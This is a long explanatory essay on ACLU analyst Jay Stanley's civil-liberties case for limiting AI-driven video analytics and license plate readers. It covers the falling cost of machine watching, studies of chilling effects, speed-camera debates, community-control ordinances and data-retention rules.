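# Jay Stanley's civil-liberties limits on AI and surveillance technology

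## Jay Stanley and his argument from cheap machine watching

Jay Stanley is a senior policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US organization that defends constitutional rights in court, before legislatures and in public debate. He has written about technology and privacy there since 2001. He edits the organization's Free Future blog, and the ACLU credits him with hundreds of reports, white papers and posts. The subjects of his work from the summer of 2026 include license plate readers, police drones and AI-assisted police reports. According to an earlier ACLU biography, he previously worked at the technology research firm Forrester and at Facts on File's *World News Digest*, and he has a master's degree in American history.

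Stanley has never published his principles as a single code, so a reader has to piece them together from his posts and reports and separate them from ACLU positions that his colleagues wrote. Most of his principles rest on the argument that the cost of having people watch used to limit surveillance, that AI is removing this limit, and that law has to replace it.

### From recording to watching

Stanley set out the argument in *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance* (2019), a report on video analytics, which is software that interprets video so that people can search it or receive alerts without having watched it. He begins with a convenience store in the 1980s, where a big, expensive camera was wired to a video recorder in the back room. Over the following decades, cameras became cheaper, sharper and far more common. Stanley cites a 2014 industry estimate of one camera for every eight people in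 the United States, or about 40 million cameras. Yet little had changed for the shopper, because nobody was going to look at the recording unless something dramatic happened.

Nobody watched the video because watching takes up a person's working time, and people are bad at it. Stanley quotes Justice Department security experts who warned that most people's attention falls well below an acceptable level after 20 minutes in front of monitors. Shops, landlords and agencies also each held their own recordings, so anyone who wanted to trace one person across a city had to gather the footage and watch it.

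The result was practical obscurity, the protection people have when information about them exists but takes too much work to find or interpret. Stanley takes the phrase from a 1989 Supreme Court decision, *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. No legislature designed this protection for video. It existed because people had to be paid to watch the footage and found the work boring. If software can do the viewing for about what the recording costs, the protection disappears, even if nobody installs another camera.

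Stanley compares the change to a phase transition. Cooling water from 40 to 35 degrees Fahrenheit makes it slightly colder, but cooling it from 35 to 30 turns it to ice. Better lenses and bigger disks were changes of degree, but he considers the move from storing footage just in case to judging everyone in it in real time a change in kind. He calls the outcome "something entirely new in the history of humanity", though he allows one near precedent, the National Security Agency's automated sifting of bulk communications data.

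The price of computing falls smoothly, with no equivalent of a freezing point, but the value of watching footage provides a threshold. Footage of a parking lot on an ordinary evening is worth almost nothing to anybody, so the owner won't pay a person to watch it. Once machine watching costs less than that small value, the owner has reason to use it, and the same happens for a great many dull cameras at around the same time. The change is also one of kind because software that evaluates everyone can produce a reason to suspect someone, whereas a stored tape could hurt a person only if somebody already had a reason to search for them.

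### What an hour of watching costs

Cheap machine watching was still a forecast in 2019, but Stanley (2025) could cite prices in *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models*. He was responding to the arrival of vision language models, which take images and ordinary language together, so a user can say in plain words what to look for. Stanley wrote that having Google's Gemini analyze streamed video appeared to cost roughly 10 cents an hour. He also cited the technologist Simon Willison, who calculated in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024* that having a small Gemini model describe all 68,000 photographs in his personal library would cost $1.68, or about a four-hundredth of a cent per picture.

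Stanley remarks that nobody wants to pay officers to stand watch where almost nothing happens, and a calculation (the writer's own, not Stanley's) shows why. A city with 1,000 cameras running all day produces 24,000 hours of video. Analyzing it with software at 10 cents an hour would have cost $2,400 a day, while one guard per camera at $20 an hour would have cost $480,000, or 200 times as much. For all 40 million cameras in the 2014 estimate, the software would have cost about $35 billion a year and the guards about $7 trillion.

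Some prices have since risen and others have fallen. Google samples video at one frame per second by default. According to its developer guide *Media resolution*, each frame uses 70 tokens, the units in which AI companies bill, so an hour of silent video uses 252,000 tokens. The table applies Google Cloud's listed prices for December 2026 and excludes the smaller charge for the model's text reply.

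| Who or what watches | Price per million input tokens | Cost per camera-hour | 1,000 cameras for a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 | $0.06 | $1,500 |
| Stanley's figure, March 2025 | – | $0.10 | $2,400 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (promotional price) | $0.75 | $0.19 | $4,500 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4.00 | $1.01 | $24,200 |
| One guard per camera | – | $20.00 | $480,000 |

Stanley's figure of ten cents still holds for the cheap models, but a stronger model costs ten times as much. The comparison with guards also somewhat overstates the machine's advantage, because nobody employs one guard per camera. If each guard watches twenty screens, the cost of guards drops to $24,000 a day, about the price of Argon. But a guard watching that many screens will miss nearly everything, which was the original point about attention.

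At 10 cents an hour, analyzing one camera's footage continuously costs $876 a year, more than the price of many cameras. For an owner who sends every second to a commercial model, machine watching is still more expensive than recording. Owners can lower the cost by sending frames only when something moves, or by relying on the simpler analytics that, as Stanley notes, most commercial cameras now have built in. For questions about long stored footage, Google offers a mode that loads only the relevant stretches and uses up to 88 percent fewer tokens.

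The other qualification is that cheap analysis moves the human bottleneck from watching screens to reviewing alerts. If each of the 1,000 cameras produces one false alert a day and a person needs three minutes to dismiss it, the review takes 50 hours a day and costs $1,000, which is in the same range as the cheapest software bill in the table. A police department that wants to save money on review can act on alerts without checking them, which is what Stanley worries about.

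### Seven dangers, and the benefits he grants

Stanley's 2019 report lists seven dangers. People who know that software is judging them will hold back from lawful behavior, a chilling effect. Operators will gather new kinds of data, from gait and disability to guesses about who is on a first date. Vendors will sell bogus or untested analytics, above all emotion detection, and authorities will believe the results. The software will discriminate, sometimes unintentionally. For example, a program that has learned what is usual in a very white suburb may raise an alarm when a Black man walks in. Authorities will be able to over-enforce rules by punishing or recording every petty breach. Whoever controls the system can abuse it. In the 1990s, using much cruder means, a Washington, D.C. police officer noted license plates outside gay bars and searched police databases for married men to extort.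 Some government uses will probably violate the Constitution, such as measuring the heart rates of passers-by who aren't suspected of anything.

Not all of these dangers follow from cheap machine watching. Bogus analytics and discrimination can come from any badly built algorithm. They also shrink, at least in part, as the technology improves, whereas chilling effects, data gathering, over-enforcement and abuse by insiders grow. Stanley says people should be scared both that the cameras won't work and that they will. Including both kinds of danger protects his case against the reply that accuracy is improving. It also means that no single finding about accuracy could refute him, so each danger needs its own evidence.

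Stanley acknowledges benefits such as "video assistant lifeguards" at swimming pools and better environmental monitoring. He would also consider an exception to his proposed ban on government wide-area surveillance for short, local deployments against forest fires or after natural disasters. He wants rules that leave room for such uses. But he says the report is about harms, and he doesn't weigh them against the benefits. His examples of good uses also have little to do with catching criminals, the main reason police departments buy the tools.

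### Why legislatures as well as courts

Americans who object to police surveillance usually turn first to the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Since 1967 the Supreme Court has treated a government intrusion as a search if it invades an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. For a long time that test gave people little protection on the street. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Court ruled that officers who used a radio beeper to help them follow a car had not conducted a search, because anyone on a public road could have seen the car go by.

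Two later cases complicated the rule. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days. The Court based its decision on the officers' trespass on the vehicle, but five justices also agreed, in separate opinions, that tracking someone for that long invades privacy even on public roads. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that police conduct a search when they get seven days of a phone's location records from a wireless carrier, and that they generally need a warrant.

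Stanley welcomed both rulings but did not rely on them. As he noted in 2019, nobody could tell how judges would apply a "reasonable expectation of privacy" to software that reads clothing or gait. Fourth Amendment rulings also cannot restrict private businesses such as shopping malls, because the amendment binds only the government. That would take a statute, which must comply with the First Amendment's general protection of the right to record what is in plain view in public. Stanley thinks such a statute is possible and suggests, for example, that it could bar large companies from deploying AI-enabled cameras en masse. For government agencies, he wants an elected body to approve the technology before they use it, whereas a court would typically rule years afterwards.

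The Supreme Court moved the boundary again in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026. A man had robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in 2019, and the police had no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant, which ordered Google to hand over location data for every phone within 150 meters of the building around the time of the robbery. Google logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 meters. The police started with 19 anonymous users, narrowed them to nine and then to three, and got the names of those three, including Okello Chatrie.

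Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, held that the police had conducted a search, even though they had looked at only two hours of movements and Chatrie had supposedly volunteered the data to the company that supplied it. The Court did not decide whether the search was lawful. It left the lower court to judge whether the warrant was specific enough and supported by probable cause at each of its three steps.

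Stanley's premise about cost is part of the reasoning. Kagan repeated a point from the earlier cases, that before the digital age following a suspect for a long time was "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", and that people formed their expectations of privacy accordingly. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the outcome but rejected this reasoning, asked why an hour or two of digital tracking should invade anyone's privacy when an officer could tail the same man for the same time without a warrant. The question applies to Stanley too, since he objects to machines doing what a guard may lawfully do. The majority answered that the officer has to choose a target beforehand, while the database covers everyone and reaches back in time, so the police can pick their two hours out of a complete record. That seems right for stored and searchable video, but it fits less well with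 a camera that raises an alarm and keeps no footage.

*Chatrie* does not settle the law on cameras either. Kagan distinguished *Knotts* partly because a phone goes with its owner into homes and doctors' offices, whereas the beeper had tracked a car on public roads, where most police cameras point. In the Washington Examiner's *An AI camera error put a baby at gunpoint* (2026), Andreia Trifoi, a lawyer at the New Civil Liberties Alliance, urged judges to extend *Chatrie* to automatic license plate readers, which record the plate, time and place of every passing vehicle. Trifoi's example is Marco Island, Florida, where readers cover every bridge on and off the island and the city keeps the data for three years. As of September 2026 this was still an argument to the courts, so Stanley's reason for going to legislatures remained.

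Critics object to Stanley's position from opposite sides. Some say that a machine's scan harms no one because no human is looking. Others say that the tools save lives and solve crimes, and that limiting them will harm victims. Those who want the technology abolished object that regulating it only makes it legitimate.

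## Does cheap monitoring chill lawful conduct and over-enforce minor rules?

The claim that a machine's scan harms no one predates cameras that can interpret what they record. In 2012, the National Security Agency (NSA) declined to tell two senators how many Americans it had eavesdropped on, partly on the grounds that finding out would violate those Americans' privacy. In *Computers vs. Humans*, Stanley (2012) guessed that the agency probably held many records that computers had scanned but no person had read, and that it may have thought privacy would suffer only once a person looked.

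### Is a computer's scan surveillance?

Stanley quoted two defenses of that view. Heather Mac Donald of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, defended CAPPS II, a proposed system for profiling airline passengers, by writing that having your data "instantaneously scanned by a computer is not tantamount to being 'surveilled.'" She argued that nobody had been investigated unless the system flagged an entry for a person to follow up. In 2006, policy researchers Kim Taipale and James Carafano, the latter of the Heritage Foundation, argued that wiretap law was obsolete because it made no provision for automated monitoring, which could find terrorists "without human beings ever looking at anybody's emails". Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, had gone further in the Washington Post in December 2005. He argued that a computer is not a sentient being, so letting it sift the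 data first protects privacy by keeping most of the data from human readers.

This argument has some merit. An officer who reads a thousand e-mails to find one suspicious message also learns what is in the 999 innocent ones. If a program does the search and discards those 999, nobody reads them.

Stanley answered the next day, in *Privacy, Computers, and Consequences (Computers vs. Humans Part 2)*, that people fear surveillance because of its consequences. They talk freely in front of strangers in a city, or to a doctor or priest who must keep confidences. Those listeners are as intelligent as any spy, but they don't pass on what they hear. A program that reads e-mail, however, can alert an analyst, or alert other programs that then treat the sender as a suspect without any human decision. Stanley thought the worst watcher was a stupid one whose judgments have consequences, and he predicted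 that the chilling effects of computer surveillance would become "just as significant as those from humans".

This theory is awkward for Stanley. If a privacy invasion is a matter of harm, as he repeated in 2019, then a scan that can never have consequences is harmless. He and Mac Donald agree about that case, but they differ over her condition that the system flags nothing. Stanley has the stronger argument here, because screening systems exist to flag people. Nobody can know beforehand that they won't be flagged, so everyone has a reason to be careful.

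The theory is weaker as a general account of privacy. If a camera operator secretly watches someone undress and never mentions it, that person suffers no consequences, yet most people would call it an invasion. Stanley counts voyeurism by operators as an abuse. The theory also implies that chilling depends on what people believe, so a harmless system they distrust will chill them while a dangerous one they have never heard of won't. The theory is most useful for judging designs, because it focuses on what the software is connected to. Under it, a pool camera that calls the lifeguard and keeps no footage is acceptable, but swimmers have reason to worry if the same camera also sends reports to the police.

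### Alarms for unusual behavior

In his 2019 report, Stanley applied this reasoning to anomaly detection, software that flags departures from what is usual in a place. Some systems look for acts that a programmer has listed in advance, such as loitering or dropping a bag. Others use what researchers call a deviation approach. Developers train the software on large amounts of ordinary video from one spot, and it raises an alarm when a new scene differs too much from the model it has built.

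Stanley finds it hard to imagine a system that would induce more conformity than one that flags deviations from the norm. People can't look up what will trigger an alarm, as they could with a written rule, so the safest course is to dress and move like everyone else. Stanley doesn't say so, but this pressure could reinforce itself. If people became more alike and the operator retrained the software on the new footage, smaller differences would stand out. He proposes that cameras never be used to cast suspicion on people who could not reasonably know they were breaking a clearly established rule, or on legal behavior such as wearing certain clothes.

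Automated exam monitoring offers a small real example of the chilling effect. Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, quote a student who tried "to become like a mannequin during tests" for fear that the software would misread ordinary movements. But exams are short and the stakes are high, so people may not keep up that kind of self-control in everyday life.

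### What the studies measured

*Chilling Effects*, by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2016), reports one of the first measurements of chilling outside the laboratory. In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, about mass surveillance of the internet. Penney asked whether people then avoided Wikipedia articles that might look suspicious. He took 48 English articles matching terms that the Department of Homeland Security lists under terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, which totaled about 81 million. Average monthly views fell about 19 percent, from 2.78 million before the revelations to 2.25 million afterwards.

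An average can fall because of a slow decline that began earlier, so Penney also fitted an equation that separates a sudden break from a trend:

views = b0 + b1 × month + b2 × after + b3 × months after + error

Here "after" is 0 until the revelations and 1 from then on, so b2 measures the immediate change in views and b3 measures the change in the monthly trend. The immediate change was a drop of 995,085 views, more than 30 percent of the total for May 2013.

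Two wars in Gaza complicate the result. The article on Hamas drew about 72,000 views in an ordinary month, but 929,000 in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014. Without that article, the immediate drop shrinks to just under 25 percent, and the trend reverses from growth of 41,421 views a month to a loss of 26,092. With the article included, the trend doesn't change significantly. The immediate drop appears either way, but the case for a lasting chill depends on leaving the article out, which is a reasonable choice.

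It is less clear how much of the drop was due to fear. Views of English Wikipedia overall fell 15 percent over the same month, so views of the terrorism articles fell roughly 10 points more than the site as a whole. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, noted that the study counted only desktop views, which mobile views were gradually replacing. Penney's series for the whole encyclopedia covered all platforms. Readers moving to their phones may therefore explain some of the slow decline, but can hardly explain a sharp fall within a month.

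Lawyers for the ACLU and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, later asked Penney to testify in a lawsuit against the NSA, and Penney did so without pay. Salzberg (2019), the government's expert, objected in *Second Salzberg Declaration* that the comparison articles were poor controls, that the data ended in July 2014, and that nothing tied the drop to the particular program at issue. In *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, Penney (2019) called that analysis flawed. The objection about the particular program matters more to the lawsuit than to Stanley, who needs only to show that people change lawful behavior when they learn of mass monitoring. The objection about the end date is more serious for him, because he expects the chill to grow as people come to understand the technology.

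Other findings on how long chilling lasts are mixed. Penney reports that Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a 5 percent fall in Google searches for privacy-sensitive terms after June 2013, but that Sören Preibusch found that changes in Bing searches and use of the anonymity browser Tor "faded quickly". Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert found little sign of chilling in an experiment on embarrassing disclosures online. In an experiment over time with a representative sample, Festic, Buchi and colleagues found that people felt less comfortable sharing opinions and looking for information when they were exposed to more data surveillance than usual. But people with more exposure overall were not reliably less comfortable than others, which would fit with some habituation. Stanley concedes that people have become used to ordinary cameras.

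Schlund and Zitek more directly tested Stanley's prediction that machines will chill behavior as much as people do. They ran four experiments comparing monitoring by an algorithm with monitoring by a person. In the first, participants recalled being monitored by each. In the second and third, students invented theme-park attractions on a video call while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed", actually another account on the call, told them they weren't producing enough ideas. In the fourth, participants imagined working in a call center.

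| Experiment | Participants | Measure | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recalled monitoring | 107 | Sense of autonomy (1–7) | 2.81 | 3.32 |
| 2. Theme park | 157 | Criticized the monitoring | 30.9% | 6.6% |
| 2. Theme park | 157 | Ideas produced | 6.07 | 8.37 |
| 3. Theme park, closer controls | 117 | Criticized the monitoring | 11.7% | 0% |
| 3. Theme park, closer controls | 117 | Ideas produced | 6.18 | 7.74 |
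| 4. Call center, to evaluate staff | 422 | Sense of autonomy (1–7) | 2.49 | 2.85 |
| 4. Call center, to help staff improve | 392 | Sense of autonomy (1–7) | 3.18 | 3.03 |

Only the last row shows no significant difference. When the monitoring was only meant to give workers feedback, people minded the algorithm no more than the person, as Stanley's theory would predict. The drop in ideas may reflect distraction or annoyance rather than caution, because students who felt less autonomous did not produce fewer ideas. Every participant was monitored in some way, so the experiments cannot show how either kind of monitoring compares with none.

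Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, got the opposite result. In five experiments on tracking at work, people accepted tracking more readily when it involved only technology, because they worried less about being judged. This preference remained when the stated purpose of the tracking changed. The results may differ because Raveendhran and Fast removed the human observer from the tracking, while in the theme-park studies the algorithm itself criticized people. If so, people respond to whether anyone or anything will judge them, which is close to Stanley's view. This also suggests that Mac Donald and Posner were right about many people's intuitions.

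In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to a later book, Penney argues that watched people not only fall silent but also act as they think others expect. He describes the case of Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter activist. In August 2020 dozens of New York police officers surrounded Ingram's apartment, saying they had a warrant over the use of a megaphone at a protest. Video showed officers holding a face-recognition report with a photograph from his Instagram account. The charges were dismissed, but Ingram scaled back protesting and turned down a "dream job". The case shows that a person whose online photograph ends up in a police face-recognition report can face a siege at home and then give up lawful activity. It can't show how often this happens, or how much of Ingram's fear came from the face recognition and how much from the officers at the door.

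The same difficulty affects research on protest. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a 2026 conference paper on China, attributes inconsistent findings to studies that treat all digital surveillance alike. According to its abstract, visible cameras make people restrain themselves, whereas face recognition lets the authorities reach organizers before a protest grows. A fall in protests could therefore come from intervention as well as from chilling.

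None of these studies compares cameras that analyze footage with cameras that only record it, and the move from recording to analysis is what worries Stanley. A city could test its effect by turning on analytics at a random selection of its existing cameras, putting up a sign at every camera saying what it does, and counting how many people linger, hand out leaflets or join rallies at each spot. A lasting drop at the cameras with analytics would support Stanley, while a recovery after a few months would favour the sceptics.

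### Enforcing every rule

Even if people behave as before, cheap monitoring can get them penalized for violations that used to be overlooked. In *Extreme Traffic Enforcement*, a post on the ACLU website, Stanley pointed out that plate readers could be used to time cars between two points and automatically ticket any driver who arrived too soon. He expected this to cause trouble because written law differs from actual practice. He wrote that every society has laws that nobody is expected to follow, and that most laws have gray areas where a sensible officer would let someone go.

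Stanley gives the example of a friend who was waiting at a red light when an emergency vehicle came up from behind. The friend pulled into the intersection to make way, a camera flashed, and a week later a ticket arrived in the mail. The camera correctly recorded the car in the intersection on red, but the system had no way to take account of the reason. Stanley says no human officer would have written that ticket. He also predicted that full enforcement of speed limits would lead to some mixture of changed driving, changed laws and resentment.

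His 2019 report applies this concern to pedestrians, who might drop a receipt or cross an empty street against the light at three in the morning. Even if nobody issues a fine, he writes, the system could log the violation, and officials could use it to "bully" the person later "if they challenge authority". He imagines a prosecutor showing a jury clips of a defendant putting recyclable plastic in the landfill bin.

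Ticketing every breach and logging every breach pose different dangers. Ticketing takes discretion away from officials, while a log gives them more, since they can choose whom to pursue from a list that includes nearly everybody. Equal treatment and quick deletion of the records would both help with the log, but equal treatment would make universal ticketing worse, and quick deletion would not help Stanley's friend.

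Stanley's precedent is Ferguson, Missouri, where the police sought out minor infractions and drew residents into the criminal justice system through escalating fines. Ferguson shows that some authorities will enforce petty rules aggressively when they have a motive, and cheaper detection would let them do more of it. But Ferguson's enforcers were human officers with all the discretion that Stanley values, and this "play in the system" did not protect residents.

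### Speed cameras

Angie Schmitt raised a similar objection in Streetsblog USA's *The ACLU's Dangerous Windshield Bias* (2018), which criticized Stanley by name. The ACLU's Iowa chapter had backed a bill to ban traffic cameras statewide. Schmitt wrote that about 40,000 people die in US traffic crashes each year, that speeding is a factor in 10,000 of those deaths, and that Stanley did not consider them when he discussed speed limits and social norms. Schmitt also argued that leaving enforcement to the police was no safer for civil liberties, because racial bias in policing is systemic and officers have killed people during stops for minor offenses.

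Schmitt is right about the omission. Stanley did say that almost everyone supports enforcement against genuinely dangerous driving, but many drivers don't regard their own speeding as dangerous, and a common habit can kill many people. If cameras prevented even one in ten speeding-related deaths, they would save 1,000 lives a year. The Iowa chapter wanted a ban, but Stanley's post did not call for one. The argument from traffic deaths also does not apply to littering or crossing an empty street.

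The evidence on crashes favors cameras. The US Department of Transportation says they reduce crashes on urban roads by up to 54 percent, but that is a maximum and doesn't predict what a given city will see. The Iowa chapter cited an increase in fender-benders after some red-light cameras were installed, and Schmitt replied that these cameras reduce side-impact crashes, which are far more severe.

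Automation leaves more room for discretion than Stanley suggested. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues gave 52 programmers speed data from one car's real commute and asked each to write software to enforce the speed limit. The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Someone has to decide how far over the limit warrants a ticket, and whether five minutes of speeding is one offense or hundreds. Police officers make that judgment case by case, but with a camera, a programmer or contractor may make it once for all drivers, and the public may never learn what it was. A legislature could write those choices into law, which would meet part of Stanley's complaint.

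### The Massachusetts distinction

The ACLU of Massachusetts has since taken a different position from the Iowa affiliate's. Its *Here's why we're alarmed by license plate readers* (May 2026) argues that properly regulated speed cameras do not threaten privacy in the way that plate readers do. A plate reader records every passing car, whereas a traffic camera can be set to photograph only violators. The article praises two state bills, S.2344 and H.3754, that would allow cameras to take a picture only when a violation occurs and would prohibit frontal photographs that might identify the driver. Officials could use the data only to process violations and would have to delete the pictures within 48 hours of a case's final disposition.

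This largely answers Schmitt's complaint that the ACLU should help design fair camera programs rather than fight them. It also addresses the problem of the log, because no record of petty breaches would survive to be used against someone years later. Stanley's imagined system for timing cars between two plate readers would be ruled out, because it has to record every driver at the first reader before it can tell who was speeding.

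The questions of bias and money are harder to settle. A camera can't stop a driver for being Black, but officials decide which neighborhoods get cameras, and a city short of revenue has a reason to install more of them. The ACLU of Massachusetts acknowledges both risks. The bills would require annual reports, and the state transportation department would have to consider the racial and social effects of each local plan before approving it. The reports could help resolve the dispute if they covered deaths and injuries, who pays the fines and how many tickets drivers overturn. They would also need to count police stops, because Schmitt's argument about biased officers holds only if cameras replace stops instead of adding to them.

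None of the safeguards that the ACLU of Massachusetts describes would have spared Stanley's friend the ticket, because the friend's car did enter the intersection on red. A person, or software good enough to recognize an ambulance, would have had to look at the picture before the ticket went out. If the city used a person, it would again have to pay for human attention.

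## Do public votes, disclosure and short data retention restrain surveillance?

The Massachusetts speed-camera bills would limit what the cameras may collect and how long officials may keep it. In 2019 Stanley proposed broader controls on every government use of video analytics. An elected body would have to approve the software after a public process, and the agency would need new approval to expand its use. Before the vote, the agency would publish an assessment of the effects on civil rights and show that the technology works. It would also need a written, enforceable policy, regular audits, and testing by outside experts for errors and discrimination.

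Each deployment would need a narrow purpose that is important enough to justify the intrusion and that milder means could not achieve. The agency could collect and keep only the data that this purpose requires. People could see and correct the records about them, and if a legal case used a system's conclusion, all parties would learn how the system had reached it. Agencies could not get around these rules by using a private company's system that ignores them. The effect of these rules depends largely on how narrowly the agency states its purpose, since "investigating crime" can justify storing almost anything, while finding stolen cars requires only a camera and a list of stolen cars.

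### From a police request to a council vote

Stanley endorsed Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS), a campaign that began in 2016, but he did not invent its approval procedure. The ACLU publishes a model law for the campaign. The April 2024 version, *An Act To Promote Transparency and Protect Civil Rights and Civil Liberties*, lists Chad Marlow, a senior policy counsel at the ACLU, as its contact.

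Under the model bill, a police department that wants license plate readers needs the city council's approval before it even applies for a grant to pay for them. It must submit an impact report explaining how the cameras work, what they cost and what harm they might do. It must also submit a use policy stating who may search the data, how long the department will keep it and who else will get it. The city posts both documents for at least 21 days and then holds a public hearing. The council may approve the request only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs and that the plan protects civil liberties. It must also find that no community will suffer a disparate impact, a condition few police tools could meet if the council took it literally.

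After approval, the department reports every year on how it used the readers, who it shared data with, what complaints it received and which census tracts the cameras were in. The council then decides whether the readers still meet the standard. Tools the police already owned go through the same procedure, and the police must stop using them if the council has not approved them within 180 days of the submission. Anyone can sue over a violation. A knowing violation is a misdemeanor with a fine of up to $2,500, and the city must delete data it collected unlawfully.

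These penalties go further than Stanley's list, but unlike his list, the bill does not explicitly require a department to show that a tool works or to let outsiders test it.

### Outside tests and audit logs

Stanley argued for independent testing in *Communities Should Reject Surveillance Products Whose Makers Won't Allow Them to be Independently Evaluated* (2024). He sees no reason to argue about privacy and police power if the product doesn't work. His main example is Flock Safety, the dominant US seller of plate readers, which had refused to let the testing firm IPVM obtain one of its cameras, although IPVM had tested all of Flock's major competitors. A company can block testing more easily when it sells a cloud subscription, because it keeps control of the equipment. A council can easily insist on a test before it buys. But a good result would answer only the objection about accuracy,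 and a more accurate plate reader is also better at tracking innocent drivers.

Flock's software also prompts officers to state a purpose for each search and copies the entry into the log of every agency whose cameras were searched. In an autumn 2025 post for the ACLU, Stanley acknowledged that these logs had exposed searches made for immigration authorities and a Texas department's search for a woman who had had an abortion, but he argued that officers learn from such exposure to write less. He cited an analysis of 11.4 million nationwide searches in which more than 14 percent of the entries, or about 1.6 million, contained only the word "investigation". Flock also offers a field for case numbers, but officers can make up the numbers, which mean little to outsiders.

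Legal requirements have not stopped police from searching license plate data without giving a clear reason. WVTF's *Virginia police often search ALPR surveillance data for vague reasons* (2026) describes a hunt in Norfolk for a car that had struck an officer. Police searched for its plate nearly 900 times, and the reasons they entered under a new state law included "inv" and "123". The Austin Chronicle's *Emails Reveal Improper Use by APD of License Plate Reader Program* reports that more than a fifth of Austin searches in two separate quarters had neither a case number nor a clear reason.

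The software records the plate and the time whatever the officer types, so logs can still catch abuse if somebody reads them and asks questions. The Institute for Justice (2026), a public-interest law firm, lists a Florida deputy whom police arrested for allegedly searching 300 times for a woman he wanted to date. Reporters had noticed odd patterns in the audit data. Frequency alone does not prove abuse, since Norfolk's 900 searches were for a real suspect, and a single politically motivated search would not stand out.

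In *Who Watches the Watchers?*, H.C. van Pelt calls unredacted logs of police license plate searches the only functional check on abuse and accuses the ACLU of supporting laws that would make publishing them illegal. These logs can reveal which drivers the police looked up, including people who did nothing wrong. A city could replace each plate with a consistent code, which would hide the driver but still show 300 searches for one car.

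### Three minutes or five years

Short retention makes logs less important because it leaves little to search. A plate reader can check each passing car against a list of wanted plates and delete the record if there is no match, or it can keep every record for police to search later. New Hampshire requires police to delete non-matching plates within three minutes. In *Beware of Other License Plate Surveillance Companies Besides Flock*, Stanley (2026) recommends that rule or, failing that, a 48-hour limit.

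The table shows how many location records police would hold on a car that passes ten readers a day and is not on a hot list.

| Retention period | Example | Records on file |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | New Hampshire | Almost always 0 |
| 48 hours | Stanley's fallback | 20 |
| 7 days | Flock's default | 70 |
| 21 days | Denver's contract with Axon | 210 |
| 30 days | Axon's default | 300 |
| 1 year | Flock's maximum | 3,650 |
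| 5 years | New York police | About 18,250 |

Under the three-minute rule, the police would have a record of this car for about half an hour a day, and never more than a few minutes of its movements. With 300 records, they could often infer where the driver works, worships and sees a doctor. Flock claims 20 billion scans a month across its network, so if every customer kept to its seven-day default, nearly five billion would still be on file at any moment.

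Investigators want longer retention periods because they often learn of a crime after the car has gone. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use of Automated License Plate Readers* (2026) lists gathering evidence, identifying suspects and analyzing crime scenes among police uses, and much of that work concerns past events. Magill and Harnden (2026), in *SB 1516*, sent Oregon legislators success stories on behalf of the state's sheriffs and police chiefs. If a family returns from a two-week vacation to a burgled house, a 48-hour rule may already have erased the record of the burglar's car. A 30-day rule would have kept that record, but it would also have kept the records of everyone else's cars.

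Short retention does hinder some investigations, and departments could show how much by publishing the age of the records that led to arrests. If most were less than two days old, Stanley's fallback would hinder investigators little. The model bill also lets a policy set conditions for keeping some data longer, so police could preserve the records from around a known crime scene and delete the rest.

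Deleting data quickly does not protect a driver from a false match. *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* (2022), a fact sheet urging Portland, Oregon, to adopt a surveillance ordinance, describes how seven San Francisco officers pointed guns at Denise Green after a license plate reader got one digit of her plate wrong. The city paid her $495,000.

Sharing multiplies the effect of long retention. Flock says that three-quarters of its police customers take part in its nationwide search. The ACLU's *How to Fight Deployment of Flock and Other Mass Surveillance License Plate Readers* (2026) reports that police in Syracuse, New York, joined by mistake, and that their data was then open to 4.4 million searches in one year. Many of these were probably nationwide searches that were not aimed at Syracuse, but they still meant that officers anywhere could find a Syracuse driver without asking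 the police there. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), from the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, found that at least eight agencies in Washington state had opened their networks directly to the US Border Patrol at some point in 2025.

### How often councils refuse

By December 2026, 26 jurisdictions with nearly 18 million residents had adopted CCOPS laws, according to the ACLU of Georgia's *Protect our Privacy* (2026). Their councils seldom refuse a request to use surveillance technology. *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* counted one permanent refusal in seven jurisdictions between June 2016 and January 2022. Santa Clara County had proposed policies for more than 130 types of technology and the other six averaged about ten each, so there was roughly one permanent refusal per 190 proposed policies. Seattle's council had approved eight police technologies and rejected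 none by September 2021, according to legal scholar Vincent Southerland's *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance Technologies*.

The laws may restrain surveillance even though councils refused few requests. The California councils often amended policies before approving them. Southerland points out that police may have dropped some plans without asking for approval, which nobody can count, and that cities were mostly reviewing tools already in use, which are harder to take away. But amendments help only if the police follow them, and the record on compliance is worse.

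Southerland describes police in Oakland defying the reporting requirements without consequences. Oakland's experience suggests that an absence of disciplinary cases, which the California fact sheet treats as a sign of compliance, can also mean that nobody is enforcing the law. In October 2025, the San Francisco Controller's Office reported in *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* that the city had never assigned anyone to monitor compliance with several parts of its 2019 ordinance. Thirty-one technologies that predated the ordinance, 22 of them belonging to the police, still had no approved policy. The model bill would have made departments stop using these technologies, but San Francisco's version lets departments continue until the Board of Supervisors decides.

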